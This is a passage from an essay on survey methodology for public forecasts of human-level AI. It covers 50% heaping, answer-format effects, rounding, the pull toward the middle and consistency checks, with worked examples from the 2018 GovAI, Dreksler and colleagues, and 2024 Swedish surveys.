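The correction therefore can't change the year in which the average passes 50%, but it makes the curve steeper around that year, lower before it and higher after it. In the 2018 survey, this affects the later dates. If we draw a straight line between the published means for 2038 and 2068, the average reaches 75% in about 2053. With the correction, it reaches 75% in 2038. The correction therefore matters for estimating when the public is fairly confident, but not for finding the date at which it sees even odds.

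### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that u is the same for every year in the question. Suppose that people with a view put the chance of HLMI at 70% by both 2050 and 2060. If a tenth of the answers for 2050 are empty, the observed mean is 68%. If four tenths are empty for 2060, perhaps because the later date feels harder to judge, the mean is 62%. The public would then seem to think that HLMI is less likely to exist by 2060 than by 2050, which is impossible and which nobody in the sample believes.

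Even when u is constant, the year the pollster picks affects the apparent forecast of someone who answers 50% to mean "I don't know." Comerford points this out for questions about living to a given age. A 50% chance of reaching 90 implies a longer life than a 50% chance of reaching 75, so someone who always says 50% looks more optimistic when asked about 90. Similarly, someone who always says 50% about AI seems to expect it around 2030 if asked about 2030, and around 2060 if asked about 2060.

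The formula also assumes that the empty answers average 50. Gouret's stock-market data show that many of them are at other numbers, so the assumption holds only if those numbers also average 50. *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2012) presents a model based on the idea that answers of 0, 50 and 100 are all signs that a person is very uncertain about the probability. Economists disagree about which of these answers to distrust. Comerford notes that one study of survival expectations dropped people who gave themselves no chance of living another ten years and kept those who were certain they would, while another did the opposite.

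Finally, the true mean describes only people who have a view. People with less education and lower numeracy are more likely to have none, so the corrected estimate describes the more educated part of the public. This may be what the reader wants, but a newspaper should not report it as what Americans think.

### What the 2018 answers show

The value of 0.2 for u was only an example. You can roughly check it against the 2018 survey, because the Center for the Governance of AI published how many people chose each range. The survey offered "I don't know" as an answer, so u covers only people who had no idea and gave a number anyway.

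The survey recorded answers as ranges, so a heap at 50% can only show up as too many answers in the 40–60% range. The ranges on either side, 20–40% and 60–80%, are equally wide, so the average share of answers in them is a simple guide to how many to expect in the middle without a heap. The table makes this comparison for the three HLMI questions and four others that used the same ranges. Each row gives weighted percentages of everyone who was asked the question.

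| Question | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Middle minus average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2028 | 14.8 | 20.3 | 21.1 | 2.4 |
| HLMI by 2038 | 6.3 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 4.6 |
| HLMI by 2068 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| Large cyber attacks within 10 years | 7.7 | 15.8 | 22.7 | 0.6 |
| Widespread harm from AI within 10 years | 16.0 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Widespread harm from synthetic biology within 10 years | 15.1 | 23.5 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
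| Cooperation with China to ban lethal autonomous weapons | 14.0 | 24.0 | 10.2 | 11.9 |

The excess is small for HLMI but large for synthetic biology and the weapons ban, subjects on which few people would already have had an opinion. Some excess is expected, because any set of answers that peaks in the middle will have one. Still, 24% choosing the middle option, with 14% and 10% choosing the options on either side, looks a lot like a heap. Fixed answer options evidently don't always prevent heaping, perhaps because this survey labeled the middle option "Equally likely as unlikely", which is close to "fifty-fifty".

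The survey used the same answer options for HLMI, so the options can't explain why the excess of 50% answers is so much smaller for that question. Perhaps people had stronger feelings about the direction of technology than about diplomacy with China. Someone who feels that machines will keep getting better can choose an answer other than 50% without having any idea when HLMI will arrive.

The answers also limit how large u can be. Among people who gave an estimate, 23% chose the middle range for 2028, 20% for 2038 and 12% for 2068. If people with no idea all choose the middle range, u can't be higher than these shares. A value of 0.2 would then be impossible for 2068 and barely possible for 2038, where it would mean that nearly everyone in the middle range had no idea.

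The next table compares the formula with two other ways of treating the middle answers. The first leaves them all out. The second uses a model by the economists Kleinjans and van Soest, reviewed by Gouret, in which an uninformative 50 could stand for any probability from 0 to 100%. The low end of the last column counts every middle answer as 0, and the high end counts every one as 100.

| HLMI by | Published mean | Formula with u = 0.2 | Without the middle answers | If middle answers could mean anything |
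|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 55% | 55% | 42–66% |
| 2038 | 70% | 75% | 75% | 61–80% |
| 2068 | 80% | 87.5% | 84% | 74–86% |

For 2068, the formula's 87.5% is above the top of the range in the last column. It could be right only if some people with no idea had chosen options other than the middle one that still averaged about 50%. A single corrected figure for 2068 should be at most 84%. The range for 2028 is the widest, from well below 50% to about two in three, because more people chose the middle option for that year.

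The correction for 2068 could go the other way. For that year, 41% of the sample chose "more than 95%", by far the most popular answer. Hudomiet and Willis's model is based on the view that some people at the top of the scale are as unsure as those in the middle. Suppose that a quarter of the people who chose "more than 95%" had no idea and meant only that fifty years is a long time. Leaving them out would lower the mean from 80% to 77% and lengthen the public's timeline.

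Better evidence is available in the data from the 2018 survey, which the Center for the Governance of AI says are public on the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive. A researcher could count how many people chose the middle range for all three years. The count can't exceed about 10% of the sample, because only about 10% chose the middle range for 2068. Nobody appears to have published the count, or any other analysis of the heap of answers at 50% in public estimates of when AI will arrive.

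## Allow for the effect of the answer format

The cluster of answers at 50% comes mostly from people who have no estimate. The format of a question also changes the answers of people who do have one. The same person may give one figure when a pollster asks for a percentage and a very different one when asked for odds or a year, without learning anything new about AI in between.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

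The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a report on a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments) estimated risks to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates for the report. They were mostly from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute.

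The institute first asked the graduates for percentages. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by then. Both were between the medians for superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and for experts (6% and 3%).

It then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). This time they had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

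| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X" | Second answer is smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No change in what people knew about AI could plausibly explain a drop this large. But the institute had people answer in odds instead of percentages, showed them a list of comparison risks, and was asking them for the second time, so the results can't show how much of the drop came from each change.

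The list of comparisons clearly affected people's answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that when his team later tried a version without the rarest comparison, several people chose the rarest one left. He thought they may have been very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. An answer of 1 in 30 million could therefore mean that the person thought the risk was as unlikely as anything on the list.

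The percentages may be no better. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. She apparently considered 15% small. If a poll had recorded only the number, she would have seemed very worried.

The ratio between the two answers changed much less than the answers themselves. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when respondents answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. Dividing one median by another is a rough comparison, but respondents seem to have had a fairly steady view of how AI compares with other dangers, though not of how large any of these dangers is.

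*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three experiments on unlikely hazards. Some people answered in the form "1 in x" and others in the form "x in 100,000". The two forms are mathematically equivalent, yet the answers differed strongly. Showing people a list of comparison risks did not shrink this difference, but it reduced gross overestimates of rare events. It had less effect on estimates for more likely events. Both the odds format and the comparisons therefore probably contributed to the institute's result.

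### Are experts affected too?

A reader of the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked whether the experts' 3% for AI might also be a product of the percentage format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the employee would have been right and the published figures would still have been far off.

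The employee's argument is plausible, but it is mainly a reason to expect experts to be consistent. Someone who has told colleagues for years that the risk is 3% will easily convert that to 1 in 33, but this doesn't show that 3% was a good estimate. According to Karger, the institute had not tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters as of September 2024.

The readers also disagreed about the cause. One suspected the very rare examples, and another suspected the odds themselves, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. The first reader proposed a good test. One group would see the same rare events as percentages, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). The first group's estimates should fall sharply if the rare examples are the cause,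 and the second group's should if the odds are.

### What this means for dates of arrival

The institute asked about extinction, which most people consider unlikely. Public estimates of the probability that HLMI will arrive by a given year are mostly between 20% and 90%, where comparison risks seem to have less effect. Showing comparison risks is therefore unlikely to reduce the median estimate, 54% by 2028, by a factor of 600,000.

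Odds would distort these estimates in another way, because whole-number odds offer nothing between "1 in 1" (100%) and "1 in 2" (50%). Someone who puts the chance of HLMI by 2068 at 80% would have to answer 100% or 50%. Whole percentages have a similar gap between 0% and 1%, so they work badly for very small probabilities.

Answer formats that don't distinguish between very small probabilities can distort estimates for the very near future. A sceptic who gives a 1% chance of HLMI by next year might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If she had to choose from preset ranges, like those in the 2018 survey, she would pick "less than 5%", and the researchers would count her answer as 2.5%. If a tenth of the sample did the same but thought the chance was close to zero, their answers would add a quarter of a percentage point to the average when they should add almost nothing. An error of that size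 is harmless when the average is 54% but serious when it is 1%.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The 2018 survey asked about HLMI with fixed-year questions. A fixed-probability question instead names a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year by which it is reached. Both ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so a perfectly consistent person would describe the same curve either way. AI researchers described different curves in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which also noted that earlier work gave no clear guidance on which form is more accurate.

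In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, chosen to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They asked about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives and feels things from its own point of view. This is a different event from HLMI, since a machine might do every job without feeling anything, but the question has the same structure.

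Each person answered one of two versions of the question. People shown fixed years estimated the probability that such AI already existed, then the probabilities for 2034 and 2100. People shown fixed probabilities typed the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Form | Question | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed year | Chance in 2024 | 5% | 0–25% |
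| Fixed year | Chance by 2034 | 30% | 6.5–60% |
| Fixed year | Chance by 2100 | 60% | 24–95% |
| Fixed probability | Year for 10% | 2030 | 2027–2046 |
| Fixed probability | Year for 50% | 2050 | 2034–2100 |
| Fixed probability | Year for 90% | 2075 | 2040–2150 |

To compare the two groups, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They then pooled the public with a sample of AI researchers and tested whether the year in which the curves reach 50% differed between the forms. They found no significant difference (p = 0.88), but the public's fitted medians for other years are far apart.

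| Year | Fixed-year group | Fixed-probability group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 27% | 10% | 17 |
| 2034 | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| 2040 | 41% | 29% | 12 |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2060 | 56% | 73% | 17 |
| 2080 | 66% | 90% | 24 |
| 2100 | 70% | 97% | 27 |

The two curves cross in 2050, at almost exactly 50%, so a test of the 50% year couldn't have detected the difference between them. Both forms would give a journalist the same year for even odds, but different probabilities for other years. With one form, the probability is 30% by 2034 and just over two-thirds by 2100, while with the other it is 15% by 2034 and close to 100% by 2100.

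### What a missing "never" does

The fixed-probability group's curve is steep largely because its answer box accepted only a year. After the forecasts, the researchers asked everyone how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would never exist, and the public's median answer was 25%.

If the chance of "never" is 25%, the chance of arrival by any year can't exceed 75%, so no year is a correct answer to the question of when the chance will reach 90%. The same is true for anyone who puts "never" above 10%, as at least half the public did. A quarter of the public put "never" at 70% or more, so for them even the question about 50% had no correct answer.

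People in this position could type a year far in the future, and some evidently did, since the mean year for 90% was 2282. They could also guess an ordinary year to get past the question. Or they could answer as though the question read "if it ever happens, when?" In that case the overall probability is

chance by that year = (1 − q) × stated probability

where q is the chance of "never". With q at 25%, the group's "90% by 2075" becomes 67.5% by 2075. The fixed-year group's curve is at about 61% in that year, so this reading removes most of the difference late in the century. However, it also turns "50% by 2050" into 37.5%, where the two groups had agreed, and makes the gap in 2030 slightly wider. It can't be the whole explanation.

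Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made the dates earlier and less reliable. Their data cleaning may have added a little to this. They discarded years of 9999 or later, which a person might type to mean "never", along with answers in an impossible order. They can't have discarded many answers, because 730 forecasts remain and 769 people answered the question about "never".

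The fitting also seems to have excluded some sceptics. The fixed-year group's median for 2100 rose from 60% in the raw answers to 70% after fitting. The researchers left out 109 of the 1,223 respondents (a total that includes the AI researchers) because no curve matched their answers closely enough. Since the fitted curves had to pass very close to the original answers, the rise probably means that people with low figures for 2100 were more likely to be left out.

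A fixed-year question needs no "never" option, because a sceptic can give a low probability for every year. The answers still don't show whether someone expects the event in 2150 or thinks it impossible, so the separate question about "never" is useful with either format.

Fixed-probability questions do have an advantage. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 online respondents forecast quantities such as the value of the dollar in roubles on a given day. They either spread 100% over ranges of values or named the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. People's accuracy in the first and last surveys correlated at 0.26 with ranges and 0.58 with fixed probabilities, so fixed probabilities were much better for identifying who forecasts well. But some people gave their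 five values in an impossible order, which suggests that they were confused.

This finding carries over poorly to AI. The dollar will certainly have some value in roubles on the day in question, so a forecaster can match a value to every probability. But transformative AI may never arrive, so there may be no year by which a forecaster thinks its probability will reach, say, 90%.

### Lists, ranges and sliders

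Earlier in the same survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked for the first year in which AI would be more likely than not to have each of eight mental capacities. People chose from "2024", "2034", "2100 or later" and "never". For subjective experience, 18% chose 2024, 36% chose 2034, 21% chose 2100 or later and 24% chose never.

In the list question, 54% said the event would be more likely than not by 2034. Later in the survey, fewer than half of the fixed-year group gave it even a 50% chance by that year. Part of the difference may come from the definition, which was shorter in the list question and didn't mention pain or pleasure. But the list also had no options between 2034 and 2100. Someone with 2050 in mind should have chosen "2100 or later", since the event would not yet be more likely than not in 2034, but may well have chosen 2034 because it was closer to 2050.

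Lists also affect what respondents consider a normal answer. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, the last option was "more than 20 years", so a respondent who expected expert-level AI in 2050 had to choose the most extreme option. A list in 25-year steps up to 2150 would probably have produced later dates.

Economists face this problem in surveys of expected inflation, in which people often divide 100% among ranges that the survey's designers chose in advance. If most of the ranges are below 8%, they imply that higher inflation would be abnormal, and someone who expects 15% can only choose the open-ended top range. When economists moved the ranges up or down, people's stated expectations moved too. Economists can instead ask for the lowest and highest values a person thinks possible, then narrow in on the value she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low.

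The number of options also affects the estimates. People who divide 100% among several descriptions tend to give something to each, so they often give a description more in total when researchers split it in two. In the 2026 study of AI's economic effects, the public gave 18% to rapid progress by 2030. If the researchers had split that option in two, such as "rapid" and "extremely rapid", the pair would probably have received more than 18%, even though nobody would have been more optimistic about AI.

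If a slider's handle starts at 50%, a respondent who leaves it there records 50%, and those who move it may stop too close to 50%. Pollsters can measure this effect by starting the handle at a random position for each respondent and checking whether higher starting positions lead to higher answers. Few published polls include the starting position. The questionnaire from Dreksler and colleagues, for example, gives the two ends of the scale but no starting point.

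Asking people to draw a distribution may work better than any of these. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014) compared people who drew a whole distribution with people who answered ordinary questions about it. Drawing was more accurate on ten measures, even after the researchers cleaned up the ordinary answers, and irrelevant changes in presentation seemed to affect it less. Those tasks had correct answers, so the result shows that drawing helps people report what they know. It doesn't show whether they know anything about when AI will arrive.

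### Several years in a row

The answer format may have influenced the 2018 survey's estimates for 10, 20 and 50 years. Among people who gave an estimate, the median answer was the fourth of the seven ranges (40–60%) for 10 years, the fifth for 20 years and the sixth for 50 years. People may have started in the middle because they had no idea, then moved up one range each time because they knew that arrival by a later date must be at least as likely.

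The numbers in other surveys look similar:

| Survey | Medians in order | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI pilot, 2017 | 44%, 62%, 83% | 18 points for 10 years | 21 points for 30 years |
| GovAI, 2018 | 54%, 70%, 88% | 16 points for 10 years | 18 points for 30 years |
| Dreksler and colleagues, fixed years | 5%, 30%, 60% | 25 points for 10 years | 30 points for 66 years |

The steps in each survey are nearly equal, although the second step covers at least three times as many years as the first. People would produce this pattern if they added about the same amount to their estimate with each new question.

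A real belief could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 54% chance of arriving in the first decade, and the same chance in each later decade if it hasn't yet arrived, would give 79% for 20 years and 98% for 50. The actual medians rise more slowly, but so would the estimates of someone who thinks that if the current wave of progress fails, the next could be a long time coming. Her estimates would rise more slowly still if she also saw a substantial chance that HLMI will never arrive.

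The third survey is some evidence against the suspicion, since its respondents began at 5% rather than near the middle. But their first question was about the present, for which it was easy to give a low answer, so the survey provides little evidence of how people answer when the first question is about a decade from now.

A pollster could find out which explanation is right by varying which question people answer first. The table shows the average first answer to expect under each explanation, based on the 2018 means.

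| First question is about | If people report a view | If people start near the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years from now | 54% | 54% |
| 20 years from now | 70% | about 54% |
| 50 years from now | 80% | about 54% |

This wouldn't take a large survey. The usual rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is

people per group = 16 × s² ÷ d²

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference. In the fixed-year group of Dreksler and colleagues, s was between 32 and 36 for the two future years. With s at 35, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, and the difference at stake for 50 years is 26.

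A second test would vary the number of questions, asking half the sample about 10 and 50 years and the other half about 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If people move up one range with each question, the second half will give higher probabilities for 50 years. The existing 2018 data allow only a weaker check, in which a researcher would count how many people moved up exactly one range each time. Some of them will have meant it, so the count would be an upper limit on the number who moved up regardless of what they believed. Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for AI's arrival.

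### Separating a change in format from a change in belief

When two polls use different formats, the difference between their results can reflect both a change in belief and the effect of the format. A pollster can separate the two by giving a random half of the new sample the old format. Suppose the old poll used ranges and had a mean of 54%. If the half of the new sample given a slider averages 66% and the half given the old ranges averages 58%, then 8 of the 12 points come from the slider. The other 4 may be a change in belief, if the two polls recruited similar people.

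Readers rarely have such a comparison, so they should give more weight to differences within one format. In the list question from Dreksler and colleagues, 6% of the public chose "never" for intelligence (defined as achieving goals in many environments), 24% for subjective experience and 52% for emotions. The options were the same each time, so the differences must come from what people think about these capacities. These differences are much better evidence than any single percentage.

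When a figure comes from only one answer format, a reasonable rule is to ask whether a claim based on it would still hold if the figure changed by as much as another format could change it. Fixed-year and fixed-probability answers differ by about 15 percentage points for a date ten years away and about 25 for one fifty years away, which gives a first idea of how large that change could be. These gaps come from one survey on a related subject, so they are a minimum. For probabilities of a few per cent or less, one format can't establish even the order of magnitude.

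Under this rule, the 2018 survey supports the claim that the median American thought HLMI was more likely than not by 2068, because subtracting 25 points from the 88% estimate leaves 63%. It doesn't support the same claim for 2028, for which the median estimate was 54%. For 2038 the median was 70%, and subtracting 17 points, the largest gap in the table for years between 2034 and 2060, leaves 53%, which is too close to 50% to rely on.

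## Check numeracy and consistency

Some people handle percentages much better than others. Low numeracy affects survey answers in ways a reader can often detect, sometimes from the published figures alone.

### Rounding

Most people answer probability questions in multiples of ten or five. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations in the health and retirement* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) studied answers that older Americans gave in the Health and Retirement Study between 2002 and 2014. About half of them rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle, so they might distinguish 2% from 3% but not 45% from 50%. About 5% did the reverse. People also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5, which suggests that some of them think in quarters.

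An answer of 75% represents a range whose width depends on how the person rounds. It means roughly 72 to 78% if they round to the nearest 5 percentage points, and roughly 62 to 88% if they round to the nearest 25. Respondents rounded in much the same way from one wave of the study to the next, so a pollster could estimate the width from a person's answers to other probability questions.

Rounding also makes medians jump. Suppose everyone answers in multiples of ten and 51% of a sample say 50% or less, so the median is 50%. If two people in every hundred then move from 50% to 60%, the median becomes 60%. A newspaper would report a ten-point rise in the public's estimate, although 98% of respondents had not changed their answers.

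### The pull toward the middle

People tend to overestimate small percentages. Americans polled by YouGov estimated that 21% of US adults are transgender and 27% are Muslim, when the true figures are about 0.6% and 1%. They underestimated the size of large groups, such as Christians.

Journalists often blame such errors on prejudice or on media coverage. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, proposed a more general cause. They assumed that people think about a proportion in terms of odds, and that people who are unsure mix what they know with their idea of a typical proportion. If the typical proportion is 50%, their model reduces to

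reported log-odds = g × believed log-odds

The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, 10% has about −2.2 and 90% has about +2.2. The factor g ranges from 0, where people always say 50%, to 1, where they report exactly what they believe.

With g = 0.5, halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds:

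| Belief | Odds | Square root of the odds | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured g for forecasts of AI.

Landy and his co-authors tested the model on two large surveys of people's estimates of the make-up of their own countries. One covered 11,527 people in 14 countries and the other 38,339 people in 20 European countries. They made the bold assumption that everyone knew the true figures, then calculated how much of the error the pull alone would produce. Allowing for the pull reduced the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6 in the first survey and from 9 to 5 in the second. In every country in the first survey, respondents overestimated the share of immigrants, yet most of these estimates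 were lower than the model predicted for groups of that size.

The later study *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same errors for groups with no political meaning, such as Americans who own a washing machine. This is strong evidence that much of the error comes from how people estimate proportions in general.

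These studies asked about facts, but Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, included a forecast. They told 1,000 people that a man had invested $100 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and asked for the chance that the investment would be worth less than a given amount in a year. The amount varied from $62 to $134 between respondents. Based on the index's past returns, the right answer ranged from 1% to 99%. They then asked how certain each person was that their answer was within one percentage point of the best guess they could make from what they knew.

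People who were less certain gave answers closer to 50%. When the researchers sorted respondents into four groups by certainty, each less certain group's answers tracked the historical chances less closely. In a separate task about drawing balls from bags, they made the problem harder by writing the probabilities as sums, and the answers moved toward the middle. This suggests that difficulty causes the shift.

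Respondents' certainty was only weakly related to whether they had a college degree or how they scored on a short reasoning test. The pull is therefore not just a sign of poor arithmetic, and well-educated respondents who find AI hard to predict may show it too.

The pull would make the public's curve for AI's arrival too flat. Suppose a respondent says 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060. At g = 0.5, she actually believes 10%, 50% and 90%. A reader who takes her answers literally will get her 50% year right, but will think she sees a 25% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 25% chance of arrival after 2060, when she believes each is 10%.

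If everyone had the same g, a reader could undo the pull on a published median, because the formula keeps answers in the same order. At g = 0.5, the 2018 survey's median of 70% for 2038 would become 84%, and its 88% for 2068 would become 98%. This correction doesn't work on a mean, or if people differ in how unsure they are, as they surely do.

Enke and Graeber used a simpler version for their main analysis, in which a person's answer is a weighted average of her belief and a fixed middle value, estimated at 52% in the task with the bags. If everyone moves a fifth of the way toward 50%, the mean is the same as if a fifth of people had no idea and answered 50% while the rest reported their beliefs. The corrections for empty answers and for the pull toward the middle therefore overlap, and a reader who has applied one to a mean should not also apply the other.

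### When hedging makes sense

Correcting for the pull assumes that the respondent privately believes the more extreme number, but she may not. Landy and colleagues themselves consider the pull rational. They give the example of someone who sees three very tall trees of an unfamiliar species. She should guess that the species is taller than average, but not as tall as those three, because they may be unusual. Combining scant evidence with general experience in this way reduces her error overall.

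The same goes for AI. Suppose a man has read one article, which gave a 90% chance of HLMI by 2035, and knows that bold predictions about technology often fail. If he answers 60%, he has sensibly discounted the article, and 60% is what he believes. "Correcting" his answer would move it back toward an estimate he had good reason to doubt.

He may also not be moving toward 50%. In the full model, the reported log-odds are

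g × believed log-odds + (1 − g) × log-odds of the typical value

For population groups, 50% is a natural typical value because every group has a counterpart made up of everyone else. For a revolutionary technology arriving by a particular year, a sceptic might start from 20%. At g = 0.5, she would report 33% if the evidence alone suggested 50%, and 60% if it suggested 90%. Her answers would therefore cross 50% in a later year than the evidence alone suggested, whereas a pull toward 50% would leave that year unchanged.

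Some of the overstatement may also arise before anyone asks for a number. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, object that rare things stand out in perception and memory. In their experiments, people who saw a set of faces of which 45% were Black estimated the share at more than 50%. A pull toward a typical minority share could not have produced that, because a minority share can't exceed 50%. They accept that both processes play a part. Similarly, a respondent who has seen many alarming stories about superintelligence may really believe the chance of it is high, so an answer of 12.5% may not be a distorted report of a private belief of 2%.

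A single answer can't settle which account is right. The formula is safest to use as a warning about small percentages. A poll finding that the public sees a 10% chance of HLMI by next year is weak evidence that people take the prospect seriously, because many who think it very unlikely would also answer about 10%.

### Three rules that need no true answer

Readers can check whether lay estimates are consistent with one another, but not whether they are accurate, because nobody knows the true probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2040.

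The probability that HLMI will arrive by a given year can't fall as that year gets later. An event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so AI that does every job can't be more likely than AI that does every office job. If a list of outcomes covers every possibility without overlap, such as arrival before 2040, arrival in 2040 or later, and no arrival, their probabilities must add up to 100%.

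Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, checked the probabilities that 1,413 US adults gave for everyday events against all three rules. Respondents broke the rule about time if they gave a 60% chance of visiting a dentist in the next five years but a 70% chance of doing so in the next year. They broke the rule about narrower events if they gave a 70% chance of a visit to fill a cavity but a 60% chance of a visit for any reason. They broke the rule about adding up if they gave an 80% chance of driving without an accident for five years and a 40% chance of having one in that time.

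The researchers tested whether people give inconsistent probabilities because they don't check their first thought or because they struggle with numbers. They used puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so what does the ball cost? Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Numerical ability predicted who gave consistent probabilities, and adding the tendency to resist the tempting answer did not improve the prediction. Asking respondents to think twice may therefore do little for their consistency.

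Published figures for a whole sample can reveal some violations too. If every respondent follows the rule about time or the rule about narrower events, then the mean, the median and the share of people above any threshold must also satisfy that rule. In YouGov's poll of spring 2026, 67% said that AI was already at least equal to professional translators, but only 64% said it would be in a decade. Few people can have expected AI to get worse at translation. Probably some who felt able to judge today's AI were among the 16% who answered "not sure" about the future.

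If each forecaster's probabilities for a set of outcomes add up to 100%, the group's means will too, but its medians may not. For example, if one person gives three outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, a second gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, and a third gives them 10%, 10% and 80%, the means add up to 100%. But the median for each outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. Medians that don't add up to 100% are therefore not in themselves a sign of error.

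Checking that someone's probabilities add up to 100% is also uninformative when the survey form requires them to. For example, the people who divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress could not have given an answer that added up to 130%.

### The Swedish survey of 2024

The 2024 Swedish survey is a good case for applying the rule about narrower events. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, first online and then on paper, and 1,026 (25.4%) replied between June and October. Random selection avoids the self-selection of opt-in panels, but people interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply.

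The survey asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and offered only "will" and "will not" as answers. It found that 28.4% said AI would one day produce computers or robots able to match people at every type of job. But a larger share, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control.

This looks incoherent. A machine clever enough to escape human control should be able to do whatever people do, so everyone who expects the second development should also expect the first. If so, at least 5.5% of respondents, about 50 people, contradicted themselves. The true number could be much higher, because the paper doesn't report how many people said yes to both. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because the gap is more than two standard errors even if nobody said yes to both, the assumption that makes the standard error largest.

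The answers may still be consistent because of how the items are worded. The first item covers all types of jobs and mentions robots, so it includes plumbing, nursing and cutting hair. A respondent may expect software that outwits every government but doubt that a machine will ever fix a leaking pipe as well as a plumber. She may also answer "will not" because she can think of one job, such as a priest's, that no machine could do properly. On this reading, neither development includes the other, so the rule doesn't apply.

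One objection is that the question set no deadline, and a superintelligence would presumably learn to build good robots in the end. The dates people gave are informative here:

| Share of all respondents expecting it | AI does all jobs | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Within 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| Within 15 years | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Within 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
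| Ever | 28.4% | 33.9% |

For dates up to 15 years away, more people expected AI to do every job than expected uncontrollable superintelligence, as one would logically expect. The two are level at 20 years, and nearly all of the gap comes from people who chose "more than 20 years". Many of them may have thought that computers could do almost anything in the distant future but that some jobs would still need a person. Among people who dated both developments, the two dates were also more closely correlated (0.70) than those for any other pair in the survey. People seem more likely to have treated these as two different questions than to have answered carelessly, but confirming this would require individual people's answers.

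The yes-or-no format doesn't show how likely people thought each development was. A respondent who saw a 40% chance of AI doing every job would presumably have answered "will not". If everyone who said "will" saw at least a 50% chance, and everyone who said "will not" saw at most a 50% chance, the 28.4% is compatible with an average probability anywhere from 14% to 64%.

Only people who said "will" were asked when, and they chose among six periods from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". The researchers counted everyone else as "never" and included them in the percentages. With them included, the median answer is that AI will never do every job. Among those who gave a date, the median is 11 to 15 years, and 81% expected such AI within 20 years. A newspaper could truthfully report either that 81% or that fewer than one in four of all Swedes expect it within 20 years.

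Counting "never" answers makes less difference when most people expect the event. For major medical breakthroughs, which 82.6% expected, the median is 6 to 10 years whether or not they are counted. The choice matters most for the most dramatic developments, because these have the most sceptics. Readers should also check the table itself. According to the paper's abstract, respondents projected AGI beyond 20 years, but only 5.4% chose that period, and the most popular answer was 6 to 10 years.

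### How many people fail, and why not to drop them

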